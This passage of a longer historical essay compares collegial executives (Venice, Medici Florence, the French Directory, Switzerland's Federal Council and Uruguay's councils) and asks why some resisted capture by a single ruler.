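### Doge Faliero and the Council of Ten

Marino Faliero, who became doge by the same procedure in 1354, was plotting within months to overthrow the nobility and rule as a prince. His allies included shipyard workers and other commoners with grievances against young nobles. Some of the conspirators revealed the plot, and the Council of Ten, a security committee that the nobles had created after a failed revolt in 1310, arrested the leaders. It tried the doge and had him beheaded in his palace on 17 April 1355. A painted black cloth takes the place of his portrait in the hall where the doges' portraits hang.

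Faliero was dangerous but easy to remove, because the armed forces answered to the councils and not to him. The Ten could depose a doge as well as execute one, and in 1457 they forced out Francesco Foscari, who had reigned for 34 years, longer than any other doge. Members of the Ten served for one year and could not immediately serve again, so it was hard for any of them to use the committee for his own ends.

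The nobles, however, tightened their collective hold on power. From 1297 they made membership of the Great Council largely hereditary, and Mowbray and Gollmann find that 70 of the 75 later doges came from families that already had seats that year. Over time an even smaller circle of rich families came to dominate the Council of Ten. Venice avoided single rule, but most Venetians had no say in who governed them. The republic ended in 1797, when the Great Council voted to dissolve itself as Napoleon's army threatened the city.

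### How the Medici captured a lottery

The Florentine government consisted of eight priors and a chairman, the Gonfalonier of Justice, who together made up the Signoria. Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview* traces the priors back to 1282, when there were three, and describes how Florentines chose them from 1328 onwards. Every few years a commission held a scrutiny, a vote on which guild members were fit for office. Officials put the approved names into purses, which they locked in a chest at the church of Santa Croce. Every two months they drew names in public, setting aside anyone who was behind on his taxes, had served too recently or had a close relative in office.

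For several decades this kept any family from getting far ahead. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) matched records of the draws from 1393 to 1479 with tax records. Before the Medici took over, men who had served more often were slightly richer, but the study found that holding office was not the cause. It could separate the effect of office from the effect of being the sort of man who got it because the draws were as good as random.

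Expensive wars left Florence short of money in the 1420s, and Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family, became its largest lender. The group in power banished him in 1433. A year later the draw produced a Signoria friendly to him. The new Signoria called a general assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with emergency powers. The *balìa* recalled Cosimo, exiled his leading opponents and arranged a new scrutiny with new purses.

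From then on the Medici could influence which names went into the purses, so they did not need to abolish the draw. They relied on officials called *accoppiatori*, who sorted the approved names. When these officials put only a few reliable names in the purses for the Signoria, the draw was little more than a formality. The method predated Medici rule. Brown University Library notes that Florentines had used *accoppiatori* in the 1340s, and that an earlier ruling group had introduced a special small purse for the names of trusted men in about 1387. Rubinstein, in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (first published in 1966), describes the family as building up its controls gradually. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) gives as much weight to the *balìa* as to the electoral lists.

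Under the Medici, more than a hundred families out of about five hundred gained office for the first time. A man's surname and party became much better predictors of whether he would serve. Each extra term in office between 1427 and 1456 was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles in the wealth ranking, and each extra term between 1457 and 1479 with a rise of 4.54. Belloc and colleagues cannot show causation as firmly here, because the draw was no longer random. They also find that the city began paying members of the Medici party higher interest on their loans, which it had not done before.

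Cosimo himself served only three two-month terms as Gonfalonier. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) attribute his power to his connections. They recorded nine kinds of tie between leading families, including marriages, loans and business partnerships. The Medici party drew on groups that had few ties to one another except through the Medici. Its members therefore had to go through Cosimo to act together, and he could wait for requests without saying what he wanted. Padgett and Ansell doubt that he planned this. They think the party formed around him and that he realised what it could do only later, during a war with Milan.

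Historians disagree about whether this amounted to single rule. Baker, reviewing *The Medici*, a collection of essays on the question, sets out the two main positions. Rubinstein thought the Medici differed from the lords of other Italian cities because they worked through the republic's laws and institutions. Philip Jones thought there was no difference in practice, since wealthy cliques ran every Italian state whatever its constitution. The data on offices and loans support Jones's view, but they measure who benefited, not whether the Medici could give orders. Dale Kent, a contributor to the collection, argues that Cosimo had immense authority over leading citizens but fell far short of absolute control. If the test is whether anyone else in government could safely stop the leading man, then power had largely passed to Cosimo, an outsider, by the time he died in 1464, though he still had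 to keep his supporters content.

The arrangement lasted for thirty years after Cosimo's death. After his great-grandson Piero mishandled a French invasion in 1494, Florentines expelled him and set up a council of more than 3,000 citizens. In 1502 they made the Gonfalonier's post lifelong, hoping for greater stability. A Spanish army brought the Medici back in 1512, their opponents drove them out in 1527, and the troops of Emperor Charles V forced the city to surrender in 1530. In April 1532, almost a century after the free draw for priors had ended, a commission of twelve Medici supporters abolished the Signoria and recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke.

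### Why three lasted and one did not

Control over the list of candidates mattered more to the difference than short terms or drawing lots. Spartan kings and Venetian doges served for life, while Florentine priors served for two months, and both Venice and Florence drew lots. In Venice every member of the Great Council aged thirty or over went into the draw, and no committee could remove names beforehand. In Florence a few officials prepared the purses of names long before the draw. Sparta's kings could not choose colleagues from outside the rival house until Cleomenes III did so by force. The leading man in each of these states became much harder to stop once he could choose his colleagues.

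Good rules may still need a society willing to use them. Molinari contrasts Venice with Genoa, a similar trading republic whose strong clans made cooperation difficult and which sometimes had to bring in an outside power to restore order. Genoese nobles adopted an equally elaborate system of votes and lots in 1528, but *Much ado about nothing* (Molinari, 2023) simulates that system and finds it too heavily biased to bring peace among them. Because these rules were bad, Genoa is only weak evidence that rules do not matter.

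Florence had about 50,000 people after the Black Death and was smaller than Venice for most of the fifteenth century, so small size does not explain why collegial rule lasted longer in Venice. Small size probably did help San Marino keep its collegial rule, because it had little worth seizing.

In all four states a stronger body had authority over the highest office, but in Florence the Medici came to power through that body. A *balìa* could override every other institution, and whoever controlled it could remake the rest. Sparta's ephors and Venice's Council of Ten were harder to capture because a much larger body chose new members every year. Their control also depended on the leading man having no army of his own. The ephors disciplined kings for centuries until Cleomenes III brought home mercenaries. The Roman Senate similarly controlled the consuls until their soldiers stopped obeying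 it.

Outside powers had no consistent effect. Foreign armies both removed and restored the Medici, and Venice went without a protector for centuries. San Marino is the only survivor that outsiders clearly rescued. Cardinal Alberoni, a papal official, occupied it in 1739, and the pope restored its independence within months. In September 1957 the governing coalition lost its majority just before parliament was due to elect new captains. The sitting captains dissolved parliament and planned to stay on until an election in November. The new majority set up a rival government in an empty factory on the border. Italy recognised the rival government and sent police to surround the republic, and the old government gave way in October.

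## France: from the Directory to Napoleon

In 1795 France gave executive power to a council of five directors, none of whom could command troops or serve two consecutive terms. No director became sole ruler. But in 1799 Napoleon Bonaparte, a general who had never sat on the council, replaced it with his own government with the help of one of the directors.

### Why there were five directors

French revolutionaries abolished the monarchy in 1792. A single elected assembly, the Convention, then governed through committees. Maximilien Robespierre dominated the most powerful committee during the Terror, when the authorities executed about 16,600 people as enemies of the Revolution. The deputies who overthrew him in July 1794 did not want a king or another leader as powerful as Robespierre.

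François-Antoine Boissy d'Anglas, one of the new constitution's main drafters, was presiding over the Convention in May 1795 when rioters broke in, killed a deputy and showed him the head on a pike. A month later he reminded his colleagues "how strong, in a single assembly, the influence of one man can be". He wanted an executive concentrated enough to act quickly, but so divided that no member could even think of becoming a tyrant (Burgess 2017, *Parliamentary Innovation and Experimentation in the Legislative Councils of the Directory*).

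The drafters also divided the legislature. A Council of Five Hundred proposed laws, and a Council of Elders, 250 men aged forty or over, accepted or rejected them. According to *La Constitution du 5 fructidor an III*, the Five Hundred listed ten candidates for each vacancy among the directors, and the Elders picked one. One director left each year, chosen by lot from the original five for the first four years. The presidency passed to another director every three months. At least three directors had to be present for a decision. The text has no rule for settling disagreements, but in practice three votes out of five were enough.

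Several rules guarded against an armed takeover. The directors appointed the generals and decided where the armies went, but no director could command troops while in office or for two years afterwards. They could not bring soldiers within about 60 kilometres of the chambers without permission.

The directors had little power over the chambers. They could not veto a law or dissolve the legislature, and they depended on it for money. The chambers could put a director on trial for crimes such as treason, but they could not dismiss him over his policies. To change any of these rules, the chambers had to propose a revision three times, at least three years apart, before a special assembly could consider it.

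The Swiss later adapted the idea of a directory for their Federal Council. In *The Eighteenth Fructidor* (1797), the English-born revolutionary Thomas Paine called the Directory's constitution the best-organised anyone had yet devised, though he was writing to defend three of the directors, who had just used the army against the other two. He argued that a single elected executive would only ever be the chief of a party, advised by ministers who feared dismissal. He thought three directors would be too few for the amount of business, but five could discuss it properly and still keep a secret, as they had over a planned expedition to Ireland. This is a reasonable answer to Hamilton, who thought that secrecy required a single executive.

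### Three directors against two

The new government needed soldiers before it had started work. The Convention had reserved two-thirds of the seats in the new chambers for its own members, so that voters could not throw them all out. In October 1795 royalists in Paris led an armed march against the Convention, and Bonaparte dispersed the marchers with cannon. Five months later Paul Barras, one of the directors, helped him get command of the army in Italy.

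For the next eighteen months the directors and the chambers mostly cooperated. Burgess examined the messages between them and found that the chambers usually granted what the directors asked for, though they argued about money. The election of spring 1797 ended this cooperation. Royalists won in 62 of the 98 départements, and only seven returned results clearly favourable to the government. The Five Hundred chose as its president General Jean-Charles Pichegru, who had been dealing secretly with exiled royalists. One director left office by the yearly drawing of lots, and the chambers replaced him with François Barthélemy, a royalist.

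The directors now disagreed about how to respond. Lazare Carnot and Barthélemy wanted to come to terms with the chambers, while Jean-François Reubell and Louis-Marie La Révellière-Lépeaux refused. In July Carnot proposed dismissing four ministers whom the chambers disliked. According to his memoirs, Barras had promised him the deciding vote but changed sides as soon as he made the proposal. The new majority dismissed ministers close to the royalists instead. The Directory's odd number of members had prevented a deadlock, but its decision set it against the legislature.

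That same month, troops under a general loyal to the majority crossed the 60-kilometre limit. The chambers discussed impeaching the three directors, but dropped the idea when Carnot passed the movement off as a clerical error. On 4 September 1797, or 18 Fructidor in the revolutionary calendar, the three sent soldiers to occupy the palace where the chambers met. The troops arrested Barthélemy and 53 deputies, and the government sentenced them to deportation to Guiana. Carnot escaped. A selected group of the remaining deputies, meeting under guard, approved these measures and annulled the elections in 49 départements, which left 177 of the 750 seats empty.

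The three directors claimed to have stopped a royalist conspiracy. Pichegru's treason was real, but historians disagree about whether the royalists were organised enough to seize power. Burgess points out that the royalists held only a minority of the seats and asks why the directors did not build a majority with the moderates instead. The directors may have doubted that the moderates would hold firm. Paine recalls being pleased when Pichegru won the presidency of the Five Hundred by a very large majority.

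### What the directors owed the army

Bonaparte had done a good deal to make the coup possible. He had helped supply the evidence against Pichegru, and Pierre Augereau, the general who commanded the troops in Paris, was one of his subordinates. His army had also published threats to intervene in politics. The historian Howard Brown, writing in a 1999 forum on Napoleon, thinks these threats encouraged the three directors to use force. He argues that the Directory was then too weak at home to reject Bonaparte's October 1797 peace with Austria, although the treaty put the general's plans for Italy ahead of the government's aims. *Isser Woloch's Response Essay* calls this overstated, because the republic most wanted peace with Austria through victory. Still, Bonaparte had gained a great deal of independence for a general whom the directors could in theory dismiss.

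The directors aimed their next purge at the left. Before the election of 1798 they circulated lists of official candidates and told their agents to split electoral assemblies that were going against the government, which would give it grounds to annul the result. Jacobins, the radicals whose club Robespierre had once led, did well anyway. On 11 May 1798 (22 Floréal), the directors got the chambers to exclude many of the winners before they could take their seats. The government had now overturned two elections in a row, although this time it did not need soldiers and the exclusions were arguably legal, since the constitution made the chambers the only judges of whether an election was valid.

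In spring 1799 France was losing a new war. For once the directors let the election results stand, and the chambers turned on them. They cancelled the election of one director, Jean-Baptiste Treilhard, on the ground that he had joined the Directory a few days less than a year after leaving the legislature. They then pressured La Révellière and Philippe-Antoine Merlin into resigning on 18 June (30 Prairial). Only Barras remained of the original five directors. The leading director was now Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a constitutional theorist and former priest who had joined a month earlier.

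Sieyès wanted a new constitution, but if he had begun the lawful procedure that summer, no revising assembly could have met before 1805. According to Malcolm Crook, another contributor to the 1999 forum, Sieyès planned instead to persuade the chambers to hand their powers to a commission, with a general in a supporting role. Bonaparte returned unexpectedly from a failing campaign in Egypt that October and took that role.

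On 9 November (18 Brumaire), the plotters warned the Elders of a Jacobin conspiracy that did not exist. The Elders then used their lawful power to move both chambers from Paris to Saint-Cloud. Sieyès and an ally resigned from the Directory, and Barras resigned under pressure. This left two directors, one fewer than the Directory needed to make decisions.

The next day many deputies realised they had walked into a trap. When one of the Elders reminded Bonaparte of the constitution, he answered that they had broken it themselves in Fructidor, Floréal and Prairial. He then went into the Five Hundred, where deputies set upon him and he almost fainted. His brother Lucien, who was presiding, called on the troops to defend their general, and they cleared the hall. Crook thinks the coup nearly failed at this point. Woloch doubts it, because the deputies who opposed it had found no effective way to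 resist. But even Sieyès had a carriage ready in case he needed to flee.

Crook argues that the use of force made Bonaparte much stronger, because the plotters now depended on him. The government had given him an army after he helped it in 1795, and a largely free hand in Italy after 1797. This time he dictated the new constitution, which Crook describes as a coup within Sieyès's coup. The purges of 1798 and June 1799 had not depended on soldiers, but they also helped him, because after three purges few people were willing to defend the old constitution. Many of the Directory's own officials sent their congratulations.

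### From three consuls to an emperor

The constitution of December 1799 gave the executive to three consuls, with Bonaparte as First Consul. Each member of the Directory had been able to vote and to record his opinion in a register of decisions. The second and third consuls could still record their opinions, but on most matters they had no vote, and the First Consul's decision was enough once they had done so. The Consulate was therefore a collegial executive only in appearance.

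The government announced that about three million voters had approved the new constitution. Crook reports that Lucien Bonaparte had roughly doubled the real number. In 1802, after military victories and a settlement with the Catholic Church, a more honest vote with a strong turnout made Napoleon consul for life. He became emperor in 1804. Brown considers the life consulship the decisive step, and the change from consul to emperor mainly one of style.

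### Bad rules or impossible conditions

Many historians blame the constitution. Burgess quotes Martyn Lyons, who wrote that a hostile majority in the chambers could paralyse the Directory and leave it with no legal way to respond. La Révellière said much the same in his memoirs, though he had taken part in a coup and had reason to justify it. Woloch adds that holding elections every year was a mistake, and that the two chambers often reached a stalemate.

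The clash of 1797 could have been resolved lawfully, though slowly. The next yearly lot would have removed one of the four remaining original directors, three of whom carried out the coup. If the chambers had stayed hostile and chosen successors accordingly, those three had a three in four chance of losing their majority in 1798. If the lot had fallen on Carnot instead, they would have lost it in 1799. Either way, the dispute would have been settled in favour of the chambers, which the three directors were not willing to accept.

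Stronger powers probably would not have saved the Directors either. A veto would have let them block laws favouring priests and returning exiles, but would not have raised money. If they had been able to dissolve the chambers, they would have faced the same voters who had just rejected them.

The other explanation is that conditions in France would have brought down any executive. The treasury was empty when the directors took office, and the paper money had lost almost all its value. France was at war throughout. Royalists wanted a king back, many Jacobins wanted the more democratic constitution of 1793, and only about a fifth of eligible voters had approved the one of 1795. The Directory still lasted longer than any other government of the revolutionary decade, which counts against the idea that five men could not govern. On the other hand, Bonaparte then ruled France for more than fourteen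 years, mostly at war. He had the army behind him and did not risk losing power in an election, so his longer rule may not be due only to having one ruler instead of five.

Military danger does not explain the timing of the coups very well. In September 1797 French armies were winning and Austria had already signed preliminary peace terms. By November 1799 new victories had ended the immediate threat of invasion. War contributed more by producing generals who were more popular than the government. Disputed legitimacy better explains the coup of 1797, since the three directors behind it did not trust their opponents to keep the republic if they gained power. A single president with the same limited powers would have faced the same hostile chambers, so dividing the executive among five people was probably not the main cause of the collapse.

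Historians used to treat the Directory with contempt. Admirers of Napoleon needed it to look rotten, and Marxists saw it as a middle-class retreat from the Revolution. Recent judgements are kinder but still divided. Crook points out that about five million men could vote, elections took place every year and the government accepted the result in 1799. Burgess thinks that after the 1797 coup moderate deputies and directors were learning to work together, much like a modern governing party.

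Brown is harsher, arguing that representative democracy ended in 1797, not 1799. After the 1797 coup, military commissions tried at least a thousand people as illegally returned exiles and executed 275 of them, and by November 1799 more than 200 towns and villages were under a form of martial law. Woloch accepts that 1797 was a turning point but thinks democracy could still have recovered until Bonaparte took power. Brown (2018), reviewing a book on the men who wrote the constitution, still called the regime "congenitally incapable" of providing stability, though he agreed that its bad reputation hides some successes.

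The Directory lasted four years, or 22 months if we count only the time before three directors expelled the other two. Its rules against an ambitious director worked, in that nobody used a seat on the council to become a dictator, but they offered less protection against a general. Bonaparte, at thirty, was ten years too young to be a director, but he could command an army, which directors were not allowed to do.

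## Switzerland's Federal Council

The Federal Council, the Swiss version of the French Directory, has lasted 178 years without any member becoming sole ruler. The hardest tests came in the two world wars, when parliament gave the council almost unlimited power and the councillors were slow to return it.

### A government for a country just out of civil war

Switzerland consists of cantons, small states that governed themselves long before they had a common government. In 1847 seven Catholic conservative cantons fought a brief civil war against the others and lost. The following spring, the founders of the new federal state wrote its constitution within a few weeks. The Radicals, the liberal movement on the winning side, dominated the new state.

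According to the Swiss Federal Council's own history of its presidency, the drafters came from cantonal governments and wanted to keep executive power out of one person's hands. They already knew collegial government, because councils ran the cantons too. France supplied another model, but the five-man directory its troops imposed on the Swiss in 1798 fell in a coup less than two years later. Swissinfo's *The strengths of a ‘weak’ Swiss government* notes that collegial government suited Switzerland, with its many small political communities, better than centralised France.

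A council, unlike a single president, could also include people from different parts of the country. The first seven councillors were all Radicals, but the Swiss Federal Council's *History of the Federal Council* notes that two of them, Henri Druey and Stefano Franscini, came from outside the German-speaking regions.

### Seven equals and a one-year president

After each general election, the two chambers of parliament meet jointly and fill the seven seats one at a time, in order of seniority. A candidate needs an absolute majority. Mazzoleni and Rayner (2008), in *Une coalition gouvernementale durable*, argue that this favours moderates, since no party has a majority and every candidate must win votes from other parties. Parties nominate candidates, but parliament may elect someone else from the same party. In 1983 it passed over Lilian Uchtenhagen, who would have been the first woman on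 the council, and elected her fellow Social Democrat Otto Stich.

Parliament cannot dismiss councillors during their four-year terms (three years until 1931), and councillors cannot veto its laws or dissolve it. Three of France's directors, under similar limits, called in the army against the legislature. Swiss councillors avoid such a clash by accepting defeat and staying in office when parliament or the voters reject a proposal.

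Once the council has decided, by majority if necessary, all seven members must defend the decision in public. In 2023, for example, the council campaigned for a law to make Switzerland climate-neutral by 2050. The environment minister, Albert Rösti, publicly supported the law, although his party opposed it and he had ties to the oil industry before he took office. Swissinfo's *‘One for all, all for one’* explains that meetings are secret and the minutes stay closed for 30 years. A councillor who loses a vote therefore cannot easily use the defeat to build a personal following, though leaks happen.

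A president cannot serve two years in a row. According to Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland has no head of state*, the president has one extra power in decisions, a casting vote to break ties. The council must approve even the president's speeches on state visits in advance.

In the early decades, parliament gave the presidency to the most influential councillors. Karl Schenk and Emil Welti each held it six times, while Wilhelm Naeff was president only once in 27 years on the council. It became customary for the post to pass to each member in order of seniority only in the 1890s. By then, the ban on consecutive terms had stopped two dominant politicians from turning a yearly office into a permanent one, at a time when a single party held every seat.

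### How the Radicals gave up five seats

The Radicals kept all seven seats for 43 years. Mazzoleni and Rayner describe them as a network of cantonal groups, less united than a modern party. In 1874 a revised constitution let citizens force a referendum on a new law by collecting enough signatures. Catholic Conservatives repeatedly used referendums to block the government. In 1891 voters rejected the purchase of a railway company, and Federal Councillor Emil Welti resigned. To end the crisis, the Radicals let a Catholic Conservative, Josef Zemp, take his seat.

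The Free Democrats lost their majority in parliament after a popular vote in 1918 introduced proportional representation. At the next election they fell from 106 seats in the lower chamber to 60, and they soon conceded a second council seat to the Catholic Conservatives. In 1929 they gave up another to the Farmers' Party, partly to keep out a Social Democrat. The Social Democrats won their first seat in 1943 but went into opposition ten years later, preferring to wait until they could have two.

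| Elections of | Radicals | Catholic Conservatives, later Christian Democrats | Social Democrats | Farmers' Party, later Swiss People's Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1891 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1919 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1929 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1943 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1953 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1954 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1959 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2003 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table leaves out two small parties that briefly held seats, one around 1918 and one between 2008 and 2015.

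Martin Rosenberg, the secretary of the Catholic Conservatives, worked out the 1959 arrangement with the Social Democrats. His party would help them win two seats, and in return it would hold the balance of power, since neither the three councillors to its right nor the two to its left could reach four votes without it. The chance came when four councillors announced their retirement within a few days. Willy Bretscher, a Radical deputy and newspaper editor, ridiculed the plan as a "magic formula", and its supporters adopted the name.

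The four governing parties together held about 85 per cent of the seats in parliament. This contradicted early theories of coalitions, which predicted that parties would take only as many partners as they needed for a majority. Many writers attribute this broad coalition to a Swiss tradition of consensus. Mazzoleni and Rayner are sceptical, because the parties had no joint programme or written contract, and the formula came out of a struggle that could have ended differently. They think the formula lasted as long as the balance of power between the parties supported it.

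That balance shifted in the 1990s, when Christoph Blocher, a businessman who opposed immigration and closer ties with Europe, helped make the Swiss People's Party the largest in the country. In 2003 parliament gave him the seat of a Christian Democrat, Ruth Metzler, which left the two parties on the right with four votes between them. Parliament had not voted out a sitting councillor since the nineteenth century.

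Four years later parliament voted out Blocher himself and elected Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a moderate from his own party. The party expelled her, and she stayed on the council as a member of a small new party until 2015. Only four of more than 120 councillors since 1848 have lost their seats in this way. Blocher's removal is especially relevant to the danger of single rule because he was the most powerful politician in the largest party, and an ordinary vote was enough to remove him.

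### Two wars with unlimited powers

On 3 August 1914 parliament almost unanimously gave the council unlimited authority to protect the country's security, neutrality and food supply. 1914-1918-online's *Vollmachtenregime* (2015) counts more than 1,000 emergency decrees under this mandate, many of which overrode existing laws or cantonal rights. Most people accepted them at first, probably because they expected a short war. By early 1916 the governments of Vaud and Geneva were protesting against the council's "dictatorial regime" and the army's unchecked power. The council kept its authority but agreed to report to parliament every few months.

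The Federal Council also refused to give up its emergency powers when the war ended in November 1918. A general strike had just brought tens of thousands of workers onto the streets, and many people feared a revolution. Parliament gained the right to veto new emergency decrees in April 1919 and ended the emergency regime in late 1921, although the council could keep existing decrees in force as long as it thought them necessary.

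Parliament granted similar powers on 30 August 1939 but with more supervision, requiring the council to report every six months and standing committees to discuss its decrees in advance. But only members whom the authorities considered reliable could join these committees, and critics had no success. Kley (2015), in *Mit Macht durch den Krieg*, finds that the council issued at least 500 decrees under these powers in ten years, while parliament passed only two new federal laws during the war. Some decrees dealt with rationing or limited home heating to 18 degrees. Others had little to do with defence. In 1941, the council stripped Swiss women of their citizenship if they married foreigners, partly because it thought the courts had been too lenient. It also introduced the death penalty by decree and removed four communist members from parliament.

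Hans Nawiasky, a constitutional lawyer who had fled from Munich, called this a dictatorship by delegation in 1943. Kley adds that there were seven dictators instead of one, and that they faced a general, Henri Guisan, whom parliament had also elected. Power had moved from parliament, the cantons and the voters to the council, but no single member had taken it over. Philipp Etter, the interior minister from 1934 to 1959, openly sympathised with the idea of an authoritarian state, yet he had only one vote in seven. Collegiality protected the Swiss from Etter better than from the council as a whole, which was the danger Hamilton saw in small councils.

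After 1945 the council was slow to give up its special powers and argued that it could never again govern without them. Citizens could not force a referendum on its decrees, but they could still propose constitutional amendments by collecting signatures for an initiative. However, since 1930 the authorities had been shelving valid initiatives for years, until they were out of date. In 1946 campaigners submitted two initiatives to restore direct democracy. Voters narrowly approved the first in 1949, to the dismay of the council and most of parliament. The second would have repealed all unconstitutional decrees by the end of 1950, but its sponsors withdrew it after parliament agreed to end the regime in 1952.

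*How Swiss direct democracy made a comeback after authoritarian rule* (Swissinfo, 2019) reports that some of the most committed campaigners belonged to the Ligue Vaudoise, a group from French-speaking Switzerland that disliked central government. Its founder loathed democracy and had lamented the fall of Nazi Germany. The episode suggests that a check can work even when the people who use it care little for the system it protects. But the vote was close, and the council might well have kept its powers for longer.

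### What kept one councillor from taking over

Switzerland had many advantages at once, which makes it hard to say which of them preserved the council. Some were present for only part of the council's history, so they cannot explain its survival throughout.

Referendums explain well why the Radicals shared their seats, since an excluded party could obstruct them until they let it in. They explain less well why no councillor became a ruler. The council had already governed for 26 years when citizens gained the right to challenge ordinary laws, and it stayed collegial during both world wars, when that right was largely suspended. Joining the government also does not stop parties from using referendums against it. Gut (2026), in *Bundesratswahl und „Zauberformel“*, complains that the governing parties freely oppose the council's policies and that the formula has made the two parties at the extremes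 more radical.

Federalism limited what an ambitious councillor could control, because the cantons had their own governments, taxes and police. It also gave the parties practice in sharing power. By 1950 the Social Democrats sat in 16 cantonal governments, nine years before they won two seats on the Federal Council. During the wars the council overrode many cantonal rights, so federalism was weakest when the danger was greatest, although Vaud and Geneva led the early protests.

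Another theory, that the council was too weak to be worth seizing, fits the early decades, when the federal government was poor, better than it fits the present. Adrian Vatter, a political scientist at the University of Bern, calls the council one of the weakest governments in Europe in legal terms. Yet his 2020 study ranks it above both chambers of parliament in actual power, according to the University of Bern's *Focus on the Federal Council*. Councillors influence a law from the first draft to the detailed regulations and appoint senior officials, while members of parliament have few resources. The council therefore has power worth seizing, but that power is spread across seven departments.

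No single councillor ever controlled the army. Most Swiss soldiers are civilians who train for short periods and go home. The army has no commander-in-chief in peacetime, and parliament elects a general only for a major mobilisation. Guisan, the most recent general, was very popular and could have been dangerous, but he gave up his command in 1945. Unlike Bonaparte, he had no foreign conquests to reward his troops with, and his men had jobs and families to return to.

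Neutrality is part of the reason, since a country that fights no foreign wars produces no victorious generals. But neutrality protects a country only if its neighbours respect it, and historians still disagree about why Germany did not invade. Kley lists the demands of the eastern front, the losses Germany would probably have suffered fighting the Swiss army, and the usefulness of an intact Switzerland for trade and transport. He also allows for luck. If Germany had occupied the country, the council would probably have ended for reasons unrelated to its design.

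Parliament's control of appointments and the absence of a standing commander lasted through all these changes, so they are the best candidates for a general explanation. This assumes that the same causes applied throughout, but different ones may have mattered in 1860 and 1940. Uruguay is a useful comparison because it twice copied parts of the Swiss design under different conditions.

Vatter also profiled the 24 current and former members then alive, sorted them into six personality types, and found that headstrong or highly charismatic politicians often did worse in public opinion surveys. In his view the council "only has space for one alpha dog". The need to win votes from rival parties probably keeps many such politicians off the council, though Blocher was elected.

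### Complaints about the council

In an April 2025 interview, Vatter said the Swiss Federal Council fascinated him because it really should not work. It has no head of government, no agreed programme and no guaranteed majority in parliament. He nevertheless called it the most stable government in the world, perhaps alongside the American presidency. Critics think this stability comes with slow decisions and blurred responsibility.

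The analyst Michael Hermann writes of a "responsibility deficit", because voters cannot tell whom to blame for a shared decision. Hamilton made the same objection in 1788. Kaspar Villiger, a councillor from 1989 to 2003, answers that secure and equal ministers can make unpopular decisions, and that long service gives them experience. The average councillor has stayed for over ten years. Hermann and Villiger may both be right, since a minister who does not have to fear the voters can ignore them for good or bad reasons.

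The council can act quickly in an emergency. It used emergency powers in 2008 to rescue the bank UBS, 18 times in 2020 during the pandemic, and in 2023 when UBS took over its failing rival Credit Suisse. Critics of these cases tended to worry that the council had too much power rather than that it acted too slowly. Since 2011 the *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) has required the council to inform the responsible parliamentary body within 24 hours of an emergency ruling. According to Année Politique Suisse, the council acknowledged in a 2024 report that emergency law shifts power to it from parliament and the cantons, and promised to explain its use of such law more openly.

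Slowness is a bigger problem when there is no deadline and the parties disagree. Pascal Sciarini, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, thinks the council lacked leadership on relations with the European Union in 2025. He does not blame collegiality, since all seven members could promote a clear position if they agreed on one.

Sciarini is more worried that councillors have come to run their departments as separate domains. Because there are only seven departments, each councillor has a very large area to manage and little time to question colleagues' proposals. Mazzoleni and Rayner trace this to the growth of the administration after the nineteenth century, and add that councillors seldom change departments. Under these conditions, councillors can remain formally equal while each rules alone in one field, which is still far from one councillor ruling in every field.

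### Reform proposals and the election of December 2026

More councillors could share the work. In 2019 Nadine Masshardt, a Social Democratic member of parliament, proposed raising the number from seven to nine. The lower chamber agreed, but the upper chamber, the Council of States, did not. Vatter expects the idea to return but opposes it, because a larger group needs more coordination and, beyond a certain size, a leader. Sciarini also thinks keeping seven ministers united is hard enough.

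Vatter would prefer to strengthen the council's leadership with a presidential department, like those in some cantons and cities. Many of the roughly twenty former councillors he interviewed also wanted stronger leadership. A presidential department could help with planning, but it would also strengthen the presidency, so changing the president every year would matter more as a safeguard against single rule. In 2025, Vatter did not expect major reform soon. Voters have three times rejected initiatives to change the system, including proposals to elect the council directly.

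In early 2025, the search for a successor to Defence Minister Viola Amherd revived the debate about workload. Several strong candidates withdrew, some because the job would leave too little time for their families. Vatter thought two people sharing one seat was unrealistic, since councillors would not want to give up power.

The current argument is about who will replace the economics minister, Guy Parmelin of the Swiss People's Party, who leaves at the end of December 2026 after eleven years. The election is on 9 December (Swissinfo, *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin*, 2026). Parmelin comes from French-speaking Switzerland, and his colleague Elisabeth Baume-Schneider wants the seat to stay there (Meier, *Baume-Schneider hat eine klare Vorstellung, wer auf Parmelin folgen soll*, 2026). Gut, a lawyer and former newspaper editor, objects that choosing from the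 Swiss People's Party's official candidates would halve French speakers' representation.

Parliament could elect another member of the party, but the party expels anyone who accepts a seat without its nomination. Gut argues that this rule takes away much of parliament's choice. If parliament defied the party and the new councillor accepted expulsion, the largest party would again hold only one seat, as it did for several years after Blocher's removal. In late November, Gut considered the outcome open.

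## Uruguay's two collegial governments

Uruguay has put a council in charge of its government twice, from 1919 to 1933 and from 1952 to 1967, which is the closest any other country has come to trying the Swiss design. A president abolished the first council in a coup, and voters abolished the second in a referendum. Six years after the second council ended, the country became a dictatorship.

### Why Batlle wanted a council

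For most of the nineteenth century two parties, the Colorados and the Blancos (officially the National Party), fought over the presidency, often in open war. Chasquetti, in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*, counts 23 presidents in the first forty years after independence, only eight of whom had won office by the constitutional procedure. Parliament elected the president, and the president appointed the chief of each department, or province, who could usually secure the parliamentary seats there for the president's party, so the party in power could stay in power. After a civil war ended in 1872, the Colorados made an unwritten promise to leave four of the thirteen departments to the Blancos. Colorado presidents later stopped honouring it, and the Blancos took up arms again in the 1890s.

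José Batlle y Ordóñez, a Colorado, was president when his side won Uruguay's last major civil war, in 1904. After his first term he lived for some months in Switzerland, and in March 1913, during his second, he published a plan to replace the president with a board of nine. He later explained that under the existing constitution, luck might at any time give the country an ill-intentioned president with enough power to sweep aside its institutions and become dictator. Franklin had made much the same argument in Philadelphia.

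Batlle's opponents thought he was trying to keep his party in office. Voters would have replaced one member a year, so the Blancos would have needed to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority. Critics compared the plan to the long rule of the Mexican dictator Porfirio Díaz, and part of Batlle's own party agreed with them.

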